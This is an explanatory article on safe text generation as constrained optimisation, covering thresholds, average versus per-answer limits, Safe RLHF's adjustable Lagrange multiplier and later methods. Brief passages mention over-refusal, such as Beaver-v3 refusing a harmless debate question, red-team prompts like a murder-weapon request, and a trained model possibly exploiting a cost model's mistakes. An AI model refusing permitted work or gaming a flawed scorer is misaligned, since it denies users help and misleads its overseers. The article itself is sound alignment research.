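# Safe text generation as constrained optimisation: maximising quality under limits on comprehensibility, cultural sensitivity and toxicity

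## How a writing task becomes a maximisation under limits

Constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematics concerned with making one quantity as large or as small as possible while keeping others within fixed limits. Finding the lightest bridge that can carry forty tonnes is one example. Text generation can be treated as the same kind of problem. The program maximises some measure of the text's quality, subject to separate limits on comprehensibility, cultural sensitivity and toxicity. These limits require the text to be understandable to its readers, respect their norms and be free of abuse.

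These goals often conflict. Precise legal wording is hard to read, and a joke that delights one audience can insult another. A chatbot that refuses every delicate question never writes anything harmful, but it doesn't help the people who ask those questions. Someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, and writing that decision down as a number lets other people at least inspect it.

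### Texts as probabilities, judgements as numbers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is mathematically a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible text y. Because nobody can list all texts, the model works one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) gives the standard decomposition, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. To write, the model draws one token after another at random according to these probabilities until the text ends, so two runs on the same prompt can give different texts.

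The survey also separates a condition, which is a testable statement about the input, from a constraint, which is a testable statement about the output. For example, "Answer this question about diabetes" is a condition, and "A twelve-year-old can read the answer" is a constraint. Constraints are harder to work with because the program has the whole input before it starts writing, but nobody can test the output until it exists.

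Testing requires a scorer: a function that takes a text, usually together with its prompt, and returns a number. What the quality score Q(x, y) measures depends on the task, for instance helpfulness for an assistant or funniness for a joke. The comprehensibility score C(x, y) estimates how easily the intended readers can follow the text, and may come from a formula over word and sentence lengths, from a model, or from actual readers. The cultural-sensitivity score K(x, y) estimates how well the text respects the norms of the people who will read it, so it means little until someone names the audience. The toxicity score T(x, y) usually comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, and estimates how likely the text is to count as insulting, hateful or threatening. With these four functions the writing task becomes:

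> choose y to maximise Q(x, y)
>
> subject to C(x, y) ≥ τC, K(x, y) ≥ τK and T(x, y) ≤ τT

A person or an institution has to choose the three thresholds, written with τ (tau). A text that satisfies all the limits at once is feasible. An infeasible solution is therefore inadmissible however well it does on quality, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position*, a paper on how to build requirements into machine learning.

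The formula uses T, the number that a particular scorer returns, rather than toxicity itself, and that number can misrepresent how toxic a text is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares the output of an earlier cost model, a model trained to score how harmful an answer is, with the judgement of experts, and lists cases where they differ widely. The earlier model heavily penalised answers that contained certain terms, regardless of context, and a limit on such a score blocks harmless texts that contain those terms. The paper promotes a replacement for that cost model, which is a reason to look for failures, but this kind of failure is familiar.

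How a scorer combines probabilities can determine whether a text meets a limit. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) computes one of its harm scores by averaging a classifier's probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses the maximum over a classifier's categories, and counts an answer as harmful when that maximum exceeds 0.4. A text with a probability of 0.9 in one category and zero in two others would score 0.3 by averaging and 0.9 by taking the maximum, so it would meet a limit of 0.4 only under averaging.

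### Four drafts of one notice

Suppose a town council asks for a short, lively notice that tells new residents how to sort their rubbish. The council sets the limits C ≥ 0.6, K ≥ 0.7 and T ≤ 0.2, and the model produces four drafts. The scores are invented.

| Draft | Quality Q | Comprehensibility C | Sensitivity K | Toxicity T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very funny, at the neighbours' expense | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
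| 2: lively, but thick with jargon | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3: friendly and clear | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4: correct and bland | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Draft 1 breaks the toxicity limit and draft 2 breaks the comprehensibility limit. Drafts 3 and 4 are feasible, so the council prints draft 3, which has the higher quality. Draft 4 is clearer, more tactful and less toxic, but this doesn't count in its favour because draft 3 already meets every requirement.

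The obvious alternative is to choose the draft with the highest weighted sum, adding the good scores and subtracting the bad one. With equal weights, Q + C + K − T comes to 2.22 for draft 1, 2.20 for draft 2, 2.23 for draft 3 and 2.43 for draft 4. Draft 4, the bland one, wins because being far clearer and more tactful than required raises its total. If the council then decided that quality deserved more weight and tripled its weight, the totals would become 4.06, 3.90, 3.79 and 3.63, and draft 1, the toxic one, would win.

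Draft 3 does not win at any setting between these two. As the weight on quality rises from one, with the other weights fixed, the winner switches directly from draft 4 to draft 1 at a weight of about 1.66. Other combinations of weights do favour draft 3. With 1 for quality, 0.6 for comprehensibility, 0 for cultural sensitivity and 0.8 for toxicity, it scores 1.15 and its nearest rival, draft 4, scores about 1.12. But somebody has to search for these weights, and they would be hard to defend in a council meeting because they ignore cultural sensitivity. Raising that weight above about 0.17 puts draft 4 first again. There is also no reason to expect the same weights to work for the next notice, where a deeply insensitive draft would lose no points for its insensitivity.

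In some problems, no fixed weights give the constrained answer. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example. Let x be a number between 0 and π/2, let cos x be the loss to minimise, and let sin x be a harm that may not exceed some level ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, the loss falls and the harm rises, so the right answer is the point where the harm reaches its limit, sin x = ε. The weighted version instead minimises cos x + c · sin x, with a fixed weight c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the harm is greatest. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is greatest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The curve of the sum bulges upwards between its ends for every c, so its lowest point is always at an end, and no weight gives the constrained answer, which lies between them. When the loss and the harm are both convex (bowl-shaped), which is rare with neural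 networks, the right weights do exist, but someone still has to find them.

The search also costs money, because each trial weight can require a full training run. In one example from the paper, the goal was to remove half of a network's parameters, and bisection on the penalty weight took seven training runs to achieve it. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the twenty fixed weights tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% mark, though according to the paper a finer sweep might well have found one that did. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit it for fifteen of twenty step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, is built around it. These tasks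 are small and don't involve writing, but the difficulty comes from the formulation, so it applies to writing tasks too.

Their other objection, probably the most important one for text, is about accountability. "Toxicity at most 0.2" is a claim about a text that a critic can check and dispute. Raising that limit is a visible decision, while lowering the toxicity weight in a sum from 0.8 to 0.6 also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

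Limits have a weakness of their own, which is that they treat 0.19 and 0.21 as different in kind. Scorers are rarely that precise. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a hard limit can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants, and they propose a rule for choosing: use a penalty for a preference, and a limit for a requirement that is not negotiable. By that rule the council might reasonably put toxicity under a limit and fold a mild wish for shorter sentences into the quality score. (Multiplying scores is a further option, which OpenAI took in its safe-completions training.)

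The four drafts also show how much a limit reduces quality. If the council raises the toxicity threshold to 0.35, draft 1 becomes feasible and the best available quality rises from 0.78 to 0.92, so the current limit reduces quality by 0.14. Raising the threshold only to 0.3 changes nothing, since no draft's toxicity falls between the current threshold and 0.3. Lowering it to 0.05 removes draft 3 and leaves the council with draft 4, which reduces quality by 0.18. Lowering the comprehensibility threshold to 0.5 would admit draft 2 and raise quality by 0.07. These differences measure the quality lost, but not the benefit of a gentler notice.

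### A limit on each text, on the average, or on the share of failures

The council needed one notice, but a deployed model writes millions of texts, so "toxicity at most 0.2" can mean several things. A per-answer limit requires T ≤ 0.2 for every text. An average limit requires only that the mean of T over all texts be at most 0.2. A probability limit allows at most a share α of texts to exceed 0.2.

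In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) drew an early distinction between limits on each text and limits on the whole collection. Their example is a model that must always write about sports and must mention a female character in half of its texts. Both requirements fix the average of a yes-or-no feature, the first at 1.0 and the second at 0.5. An average of 1.0 allows no exceptions, so the first requirement applies to each text. The second can apply only to the collection, because a single text either mentions a female character or doesn't.

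A toxicity limit could apply to every response or to the average, and much of the research on training uses the average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping the cost of every possible response below zero is hard to do with neural networks, so earlier work limited the expected cost instead. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the average limit as a constrained Markov decision process. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy that chooses actions. Each action may carry a cost, and the expected total cost over the text, with later tokens discounted, must stay under a bound.

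How much the substitution gives away shows up if the council's model may choose how often to write each draft.

| Form of limit | Best mix of drafts | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer | Draft 3 every time | 0.78 |
| Probability, at most 10% of texts over each limit | 10% draft 1, 10% draft 2, 80% draft 3 | 0.80 |
| Average | 50% draft 1, 50% draft 2 | 0.885 |

When the limits apply to averages, the best policy alternates between the toxic draft and the unreadable one. Mean toxicity is exactly 0.20, mean comprehensibility is 0.65 and mean sensitivity is 0.875, so the averages satisfy all three limits even though every notice sent to residents breaks one of them.

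Entesari and Fazlyab prove that mean harm can be low even when some outputs are unacceptable. Suppose harm is just above the unacceptable threshold τ with probability α, and zero otherwise. The mean is then roughly α times τ. For example, if one text in ten has a toxicity of 0.9 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.09, which passes a limit of 0.2. They propose limiting the probability of unacceptable harm instead, and apply this limit to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task. In their main setting, at most 5% of a set of safety examples may show a marked loss of safety relative to the model before fine-tuning.

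Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Every Sample Counts* that a probability limit is also flawed, because it counts violations without regard to their size, so the few it allows can be arbitrarily severe. Their own method sets a separate limit for each training example. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to refuse harmful requests. In the worst 5% of cases, the constraint measure averaged 0.09 under per-example limits and 0.31 under an average limit. In a passage-ranking task, tightening the average limit left large violations about as frequent as before, because the training improved cases that were already easy.

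Limiting harm in each training example, rather than on average, can preserve more of a model's overall quality. The model with per-example limits refused every unsafe prompt in one held-out set and lost 5% of its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions. Models trained under an average limit or with competing methods lost 9% for the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, however, a separate harm scorer classed only about 96% of the per-example model's answers as harmless, so a limit on every training example does not guarantee that every answer will meet it.

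### Enforcement in training, during writing, and afterwards

The gap between training examples and later answers depends on where the limits are enforced. Training changes the model's probabilities so that texts that break the limits become rare. This takes a lot of computation once but adds almost none when the model later generates text. However, a language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens some small probability, so training alone is better suited to limits on averages and probabilities than to a guarantee about each text.

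A system can also enforce the limits during generation by adjusting the probabilities of possible next tokens, which requires no retraining. This is difficult because the system must score unfinished sentences, and the same opening words could lead to a slur or to a quotation condemning one.

The last point is selection among finished texts, which is what the council did with its drafts. A per-answer limit is easy to enforce strictly here, by scoring each text and discarding those that break it. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system for a joke-writing competition that works at this stage. It generates many candidate jokes, then chooses among them with a model of the audience's preferences. The paper argues that modern models easily produce plausible candidates and that picking the one people will find funniest is harder.

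Khalifa and colleagues show that, when all the limits apply to single texts, the distribution closest to the original model that obeys them is the original with every infeasible text removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Selection gives exactly this distribution if the program draws texts from the original model and discards infeasible ones until one passes. If one text in twenty is feasible, the program needs twenty attempts on average, and a batch of twenty will contain no feasible text about 36% of the time.

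### When no candidate passes

An empty batch leaves three courses open: draw more texts, relax a limit, or decline to answer.

Resampling can help only if feasible texts exist. None may exist when the limits conflict, as they might if the council demanded a comprehensive legal notice at the reading level of a six-year-old. The operator can't tell from a failed batch whether the limits conflict or the program just hasn't sampled a feasible text yet, so in practice the operator sets a maximum number of attempts.

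If only drafts 1 and 2 had come back, the council could raise the toxicity threshold by 0.15 and print a notice of quality 0.92, or lower the comprehensibility threshold by 0.10 and print one of quality 0.85. Choosing the higher quality score would mean printing the insulting notice. A council that does not want that outcome should decide beforehand which limits it is willing to relax, because a threshold adjusted to fit the best available draft no longer constrains the choice.

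Hounie and colleagues build relaxation into training. Each example may exceed its limit by some allowance, and the training objective penalises the square of that allowance, with a weight the developer sets. With strict limits, about 96% of answers passed their harm scorer, and the model's divergence from a helpful but unsafe reference model, measured on ordinary instructions, was 0.2. With a penalty weight of 20 the figures were 77% and 0.12, and with a weight of 10 they were 60% and 0.087. Relaxation kept the model closer to the helpful original but let through several times as many harmful answers. That seems a poor trade for most public uses, though the divergence figure does not show how much of the difference a reader would notice.

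The model can nearly always decline, because a polite refusal is itself a text that normally satisfies the limits. "Sorry, I can't answer that" is clear and inoffensive but of very little use. Joshi and colleagues treat refusal as one of several fallbacks with different costs to the provider. Their system checks a finished answer against a list of scores in order of priority, and the first score above its threshold determines the response. An unsafe answer might lead to abstention, a repetitive one to a new attempt, and an uncertain one to an opening warning that the model is highly uncertain.

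They then reverse the usual order of decisions. The provider sets a limit on the average loss from each fallback, and the algorithm uses a sample of past prompts and answers to compute the strictest thresholds that stay within those limits. In their experiment, they aimed for helpfulness and used two harm scores and one uncertainty score as filters, with 500 prompts for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing. The measured losses were close to the limits. The method controls how much the provider loses by declining, averaged over prompts, and the resulting thresholds determine how much toxicity gets through.

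Some budget of this sort is necessary because a system that is not penalised for declining tends to over-refuse, turning away requests it could have answered safely. Hounie and colleagues address this by adding another limit, which requires the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe training prompt and below another for every safe one.

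## Safe RLHF: training with a penalty that adjusts itself

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University were also concerned about over-refusal. They wanted a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". They made harmlessness a constraint during training, and the penalty for violating it rises and falls as training proceeds.

Safe RLHF extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give higher scores to answers that people tend to choose. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Safe RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation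 (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probabilities. A further penalty discourages drift from the starting model, because unrestricted training tends to produce strange texts that the reward model overrates.

In ordinary RLHF, annotators record a single overall preference for each comparison. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives complete, well-organised advice. The advice follows the instruction better and the refusal is safer, so an annotator who can pick only one has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Annotators will weigh them differently, and the reward model learns a mixture of their judgements that nobody can later inspect or adjust.

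### Separate labels for help and harm

In Safe RLHF, annotators first check each question-answer pair against fourteen categories of harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to a prompt separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. In the serial-killer example, the advice ranks higher for helpfulness, the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and the dataset includes both rankings.

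The categories include hate speech, discrimination, financial crime, animal abuse and "Controversial Topics, Politics", so the harm score covers much more than toxicity. It covers cultural sensitivity only where an answer stereotypes, offends or raises divisive subjects. Safe RLHF sets no limit on comprehensibility. The annotation guidelines count clarity as part of helpfulness, so an unclear answer can make up for this with other merits.

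A local annotation firm supplied the workers. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required them to match the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. The labels therefore reflect the research team's idea of harm at least as much as the annotators'.

Separating the questions made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers also fell from at least 90% to below 80% under the single preference. The gains were modest, and annotators still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons. Crowdworkers also found the "artificially decoupled" criteria hard to grasp, so the team had to write two guides.

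Dai and colleagues then trained a model by ordinary RLHF on the single preferences, using answers from their first round. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Safe RLHF trains a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is given by the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first answer's reward minus the second's. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 to 88%.

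Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so no particular reward value separates good from bad. This does not matter when the aim is to maximise the reward, but setting a limit requires such a value.

The cost model C, which scores harm, gets its line from the safe and unsafe labels. For each pair of answers, training minimises

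> −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

where s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues explain the zero by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Labelling an answer unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than this borderline answer. For an answer with cost C, the probability of that label is σ(C). An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labelled unsafe, and one with a cost of −3 has a chance of about 5%.

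On test data from the first round, the cost model put 95.62% of answers on the correct side of zero. In the next two rounds, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the figures were 84.54% and 85.88%. The model therefore misclassified about one answer in seven in the later rounds, and any limit set at zero has the same errors. Training improved harmlessness far less when the team used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, so the comparisons still added information that the labels alone could not provide.

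### From every answer to the average

With both scorers in place, Dai and colleagues first write down the problem they would like to solve:

> maximise the mean reward E[R(x, y)]
>
> subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model writes

Because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this per-answer limit, they replace it with a limit on the average:

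> maximise E[R(x, y)]
>
> subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin. With d = 0 the mean cost must be zero or lower, and with d = 3 it must be −3 or lower. The conference slides *Safe RLHF* (2024) describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint, which means requiring more safety on average than the original limit does, to make violations rarer.

To see what the margin does, suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest and the model can write two answers. The thorough answer includes a risky method using petrol, and has reward 2 and cost 1. The cautious answer recommends a professional, and has reward 1 and cost −1. A per-answer limit permits only the cautious answer, while an average limit also permits mixtures of the two.

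| Limit | Largest permitted share of thorough answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average, d = 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| Average, d = 0.5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Average, d = 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Per-answer | 0% | 1.00 |

In this example, a margin of 1 happens to restore the per-answer limit. In a real model, with countless possible answers of unknown cost, a margin lowers the mean cost but still lets very safe answers offset harmful ones.

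The average version is a constrained Markov decision process, described earlier, in which each token is an action. Safe RLHF assigns no cost until the last token, when the cost model scores the whole answer, so PPO has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed.

The framework allows any number of costs, each with its own threshold, so hate speech, privacy and the other harm categories could each have a separate limit. Dai and colleagues use one cost for all fourteen categories, so a reduction in one kind of harm can offset an increase in another.

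### The price of harm, worked by hand

Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into one without an explicit limit:

> choose the model to minimise, and λ ≥ 0 to maximise, −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d)

If the model breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ increases the total without bound. If the model stays strictly within the limit, the bracket is negative, and the λ that maximises the total is zero. The model can therefore keep the total low only by meeting the limit.

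For a given λ, training favours the answer with the higher penalised score, R − λC. The thorough wasp answer scores 2 − λ, while the cautious one scores 1 + λ because its cost is negative, so the penalty term adds to its score.

| λ | Thorough answer | Cautious answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | thorough |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | thorough |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | neither |
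| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | cautious |

The preference switches at λ = 0.5. The margin d does not change this value, because it adds the same amount to the penalty whichever answer the model gives. It only determines how low the mean cost must fall before λ stops rising.

In Safe RLHF the developer sets λ only at the start. Training alternates between updating the language model with λ held fixed and updating λ by the rule

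> ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (mean cost + d)

where α is a small step size and a moving average of recent cost scores supplies the mean. A mean cost above −d raises λ, and a mean cost below −d lowers it.

Suppose d = 0, α = 0.04 and λ starts at 0.25. At first the model gives the thorough answer every time, so the mean cost is 1. The first update adds 0.04 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.01 to the logarithm of λ, which brings λ to about 0.2525. If nothing else changes, λ passes 0.5 after about fifty updates. Training then favours the cautious answer, the mean cost falls below zero, and λ starts to fall. It eventually hovers around 0.5 while the model alternates between the two answers or mixes them.

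Dai and colleagues say that λ quickly reflects any change in harm, but the formula suggests this depends on λ's current value. Because each update is multiplied by λ, a low penalty rises slowly. If λ started at 0.05 instead of 0.25, it would take about 450 updates to reach 0.5. A model that had been safe for a long time and then began to produce harmful answers could therefore continue for a while with only a small penalty.

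Two further details keep training stable. Safe RLHF divides the objective by 1 + λ, so a higher λ shifts weight from reward to cost without enlarging the updates. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 0.5, reward counts for two thirds. The method also splits the penalty for drifting from the starting model equally between reward and cost, so after the division its strength doesn't depend on λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reuses the division and the update rule for models that handle images as well as text.

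### Earlier uses of the same idea

Earlier work on text generation had already used an adjustable penalty. In *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained a program to recommend shoes to simulated customers who commented on each suggestion. A classifier estimated whether a new suggestion contradicted an earlier comment, and a multiplier scaled the penalty for such violations. The multiplier rose at first because violations were frequent, then fell and settled at 0.04. After ten exchanges, the program had found the right shoe in 74% of sessions, compared with 19% for reinforcement learning without the constraint and 52% for a version that strictly matched every attribute the customer mentioned.

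They also applied the method to a program that wrote restaurant and business reviews in the style of the website Yelp, with the constraint that the reviews be positive. Without the constraint, 40.36% of the reviews were negative, and with it, 10.49% were. The constrained reviews overlapped more with the real reviews used for comparison, but those were all positive, so the improvement partly reflects the drop in negative reviews. The constraint also made the reviews slightly less varied.

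Safe RLHF added human judgement of both help and harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), the earlier paper that supplied the fourteen categories and the labelling method, already includes a first training run with an adjustable multiplier. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, 2024) uses multipliers for a different purpose, to keep each of several reward models within the range where its score is still a good guide to quality.

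### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested the method on their reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, the current model answered a set of prompts, annotators labelled the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then the language model itself. The rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

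Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to the prompts. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed knives and guns. It also wrote a requested Python program that would use race to decide whether someone is a good government official. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

The team also changed the settings of the limit from round to round.

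| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted mean cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the team's evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers from different models, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess.

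| Judge | Gain in helpfulness, Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 237.98 |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

By the standard Elo formula, the human figures mean that Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Improving both at once is a strong result because the two goals supposedly conflict, but Alpaca-7B was a weak assistant with plenty of room for improvement on each.

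The evaluation prompts also came from the researchers. They wrote some for the fourteen categories, took others from public datasets, and held out a tenth of their own attacks for testing. The 2.45% figure therefore applies to the kinds of harm the training targeted, and it gives little evidence of how often the model wrongly refuses ordinary questions.

One of the team's examples suggests that over-refusal was a risk. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, such as smaller classes and less pressure on teachers. Dai and colleagues count this as a successful attack, and Beaver-v3 refused the request. Beaver-v2's answer would be more useful to a student preparing for a debate, and it isn't obvious whom it would harm.

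The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% also can't be credited to the multiplier alone. Over the three rounds the model received new prompts, fresh labels and newly trained scorers, all of which could have reduced harm even under a fixed penalty.

### Did the adjusting penalty beat fixed weights?

To isolate the multiplier's contribution, Dai and colleagues trained models on the weighted sum R − νC, with ν fixed. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

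This is reasonable evidence that the adjustable penalty works better than a quick search over fixed ones, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would be good enough. The search included nothing between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5, where a developer who had seen the first results would look next. Safe RLHF also has more settings than the fixed-penalty method. A developer must choose d, the starting λ and α, and the team changed all three during the project.

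GPT-4 was the only judge in this comparison. It compared each of the seven models' answers with Alpaca-7B's, and there are no human ratings of these models to support its results. Dai and colleagues describe GPT-4 and the human judges as almost consistent, and on the Beaver models the two agreed on the direction of change. But the human judges found a helpfulness gain nearly 50% larger than GPT-4 did, and a somewhat smaller harmlessness gain. A judge with that much error can distinguish Beaver-v3 from Alpaca-7B, but may not reliably distinguish Safe RLHF from a well-chosen fixed weight.

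GPT-4's instructions for the Elo comparison also mix helpfulness with harmlessness. The prompt for judging harmlessness lists the fourteen categories, then adds that an answer which already satisfies them "has to try to bring more helpful information". If GPT-4 used the same prompt to judge the models trained with fixed weights, a more helpful model could have scored higher on harmlessness without being safer.

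A better argument for the adjustable penalty doesn't depend on the win rates. In the wasp example, every fixed weight below 0.5 produces only thorough answers, and every weight above 0.5 produces only cautious ones. Nobody could know the switching point before training, and a different question or a new cost model would move it. A developer can instead set a limit on the mean cost in advance and let training find the weight.

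### A standard baseline

Safe RLHF has since become a common point of comparison, partly because its materials are free to use. The project page, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, provides the training code, trained reward and cost models, and a dataset of up to a million labelled pairs. Researchers can rerun the method on a small budget or reuse its components in other experiments.

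*BSO* (2026) trains two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 27,000 entries from the dataset, and compares its method with Safe RLHF and two later competitors. One released Beaver model scores helpfulness and another scores harm, and an answer counts as harmless if its harm score is at most 0. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses the same two scorers. It also uses GPT-5.1 as a judge, with the instructions that Dai and colleagues wrote for GPT-4. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Safe RLHF objective as a test problem. It trains a model of only 70 million parameters on it, mainly to check that the paper's algorithm converges.

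The released scorers are convenient but make mistakes. They were trained on data pooled from all three rounds, and on test data the cost model classified 85.83% of answers and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. If two training methods differ by a few percentage points in the share of answers with a cost below zero, the scorer's mistakes may account for the difference. A language model trained against a similar cost model could also learn to exploit those mistakes, and evaluating it with the same scorer would not reveal this.

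*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives one of the fuller comparisons, reporting how often each trained model beat the model that training started from.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on reward alone | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
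| The paper's own method | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Training on reward alone made the model safer as well as more helpful. The paper takes this as evidence that the two qualities partly go together, which would help explain how the Beaver models improved on both.

Safe RLHF also achieved a higher mean reward than training that pursued reward alone, which is surprising because adding a limit to a maximisation problem can never raise the best attainable value. The reward-only run must have stopped short of the highest reward available to it, perhaps because of the penalty on drift or the choice of training settings. Comparisons like this one reflect how well each run went as well as how good its objective was, and here the run that went best used the paper's own method.

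Other recent work addresses problems that Safe RLHF leaves open. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but argues that nothing guarantees the trained model will stay within the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

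## Stricter guarantees than an average: methods after Safe RLHF

Suppose a model trained with Safe RLHF writes a hundred answers. Ninety-nine have a cost of −1, which counts as safe, and one has a cost of 50. The mean is −0.49, so the model meets a limit of zero on mean cost even though one answer is extremely harmful. A safety margin of 0.5 barely helps, because the model can meet it by lowering the cost of each safe answer from −1 to −1.02 without changing the harmful answer.

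Later methods offer firmer guarantees than Safe RLHF, but several of them keep the average limit and strengthen something else.

### A penalty only for violations

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one, and applies it only when the mean cost exceeds the highest permitted value τ:

> maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − τ, 0)

The wasps' nest example shows how the new penalty differs from a weighted sum. The thorough answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and the cautious one has reward 1 and cost −1. If the model gives the thorough answer in a share p of cases, the mean reward is 1 + p and the mean cost is 2p − 1. A weighted sum with λ above 0.5 pushes p down to 0, because lowering the mean cost still raises the sum even when the cost is already below zero. The new penalty disappears once the mean cost reaches zero, so every λ above 0.5 gives p = 0.5, the best mix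 that the average limit allows, and the developer doesn't need to find an exact value.

A theorem in the paper specifies how large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Breaking the limit can then raise the mean reward by at most Rmax, while each unit of violation costs λ, so with λ ≥ Rmax/ε the best model exceeds the limit by at most ε. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. (The theorem also allows rewards down to −Rmax. The possible gain is then twice as large, and this argument needs twice the λ.)

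The guarantee covers the best possible model under this objective, but neural-network training may not find that model. The experiments also used a moderate λ chosen by trial, without calculating Rmax, so the guarantee may not hold for the trained model.

The problem with averaging also remains. The paper says its objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", because a limit on the worst answer would make training brittle. For the hundred answers above, the mean is below zero, so the penalty is zero. The paper's own cost model scores answers between 0 and 1, which limits how much a very safe answer can offset unsafe ones. But with τ = 0.1, one answer in ten could still have the maximum cost if the others had none.

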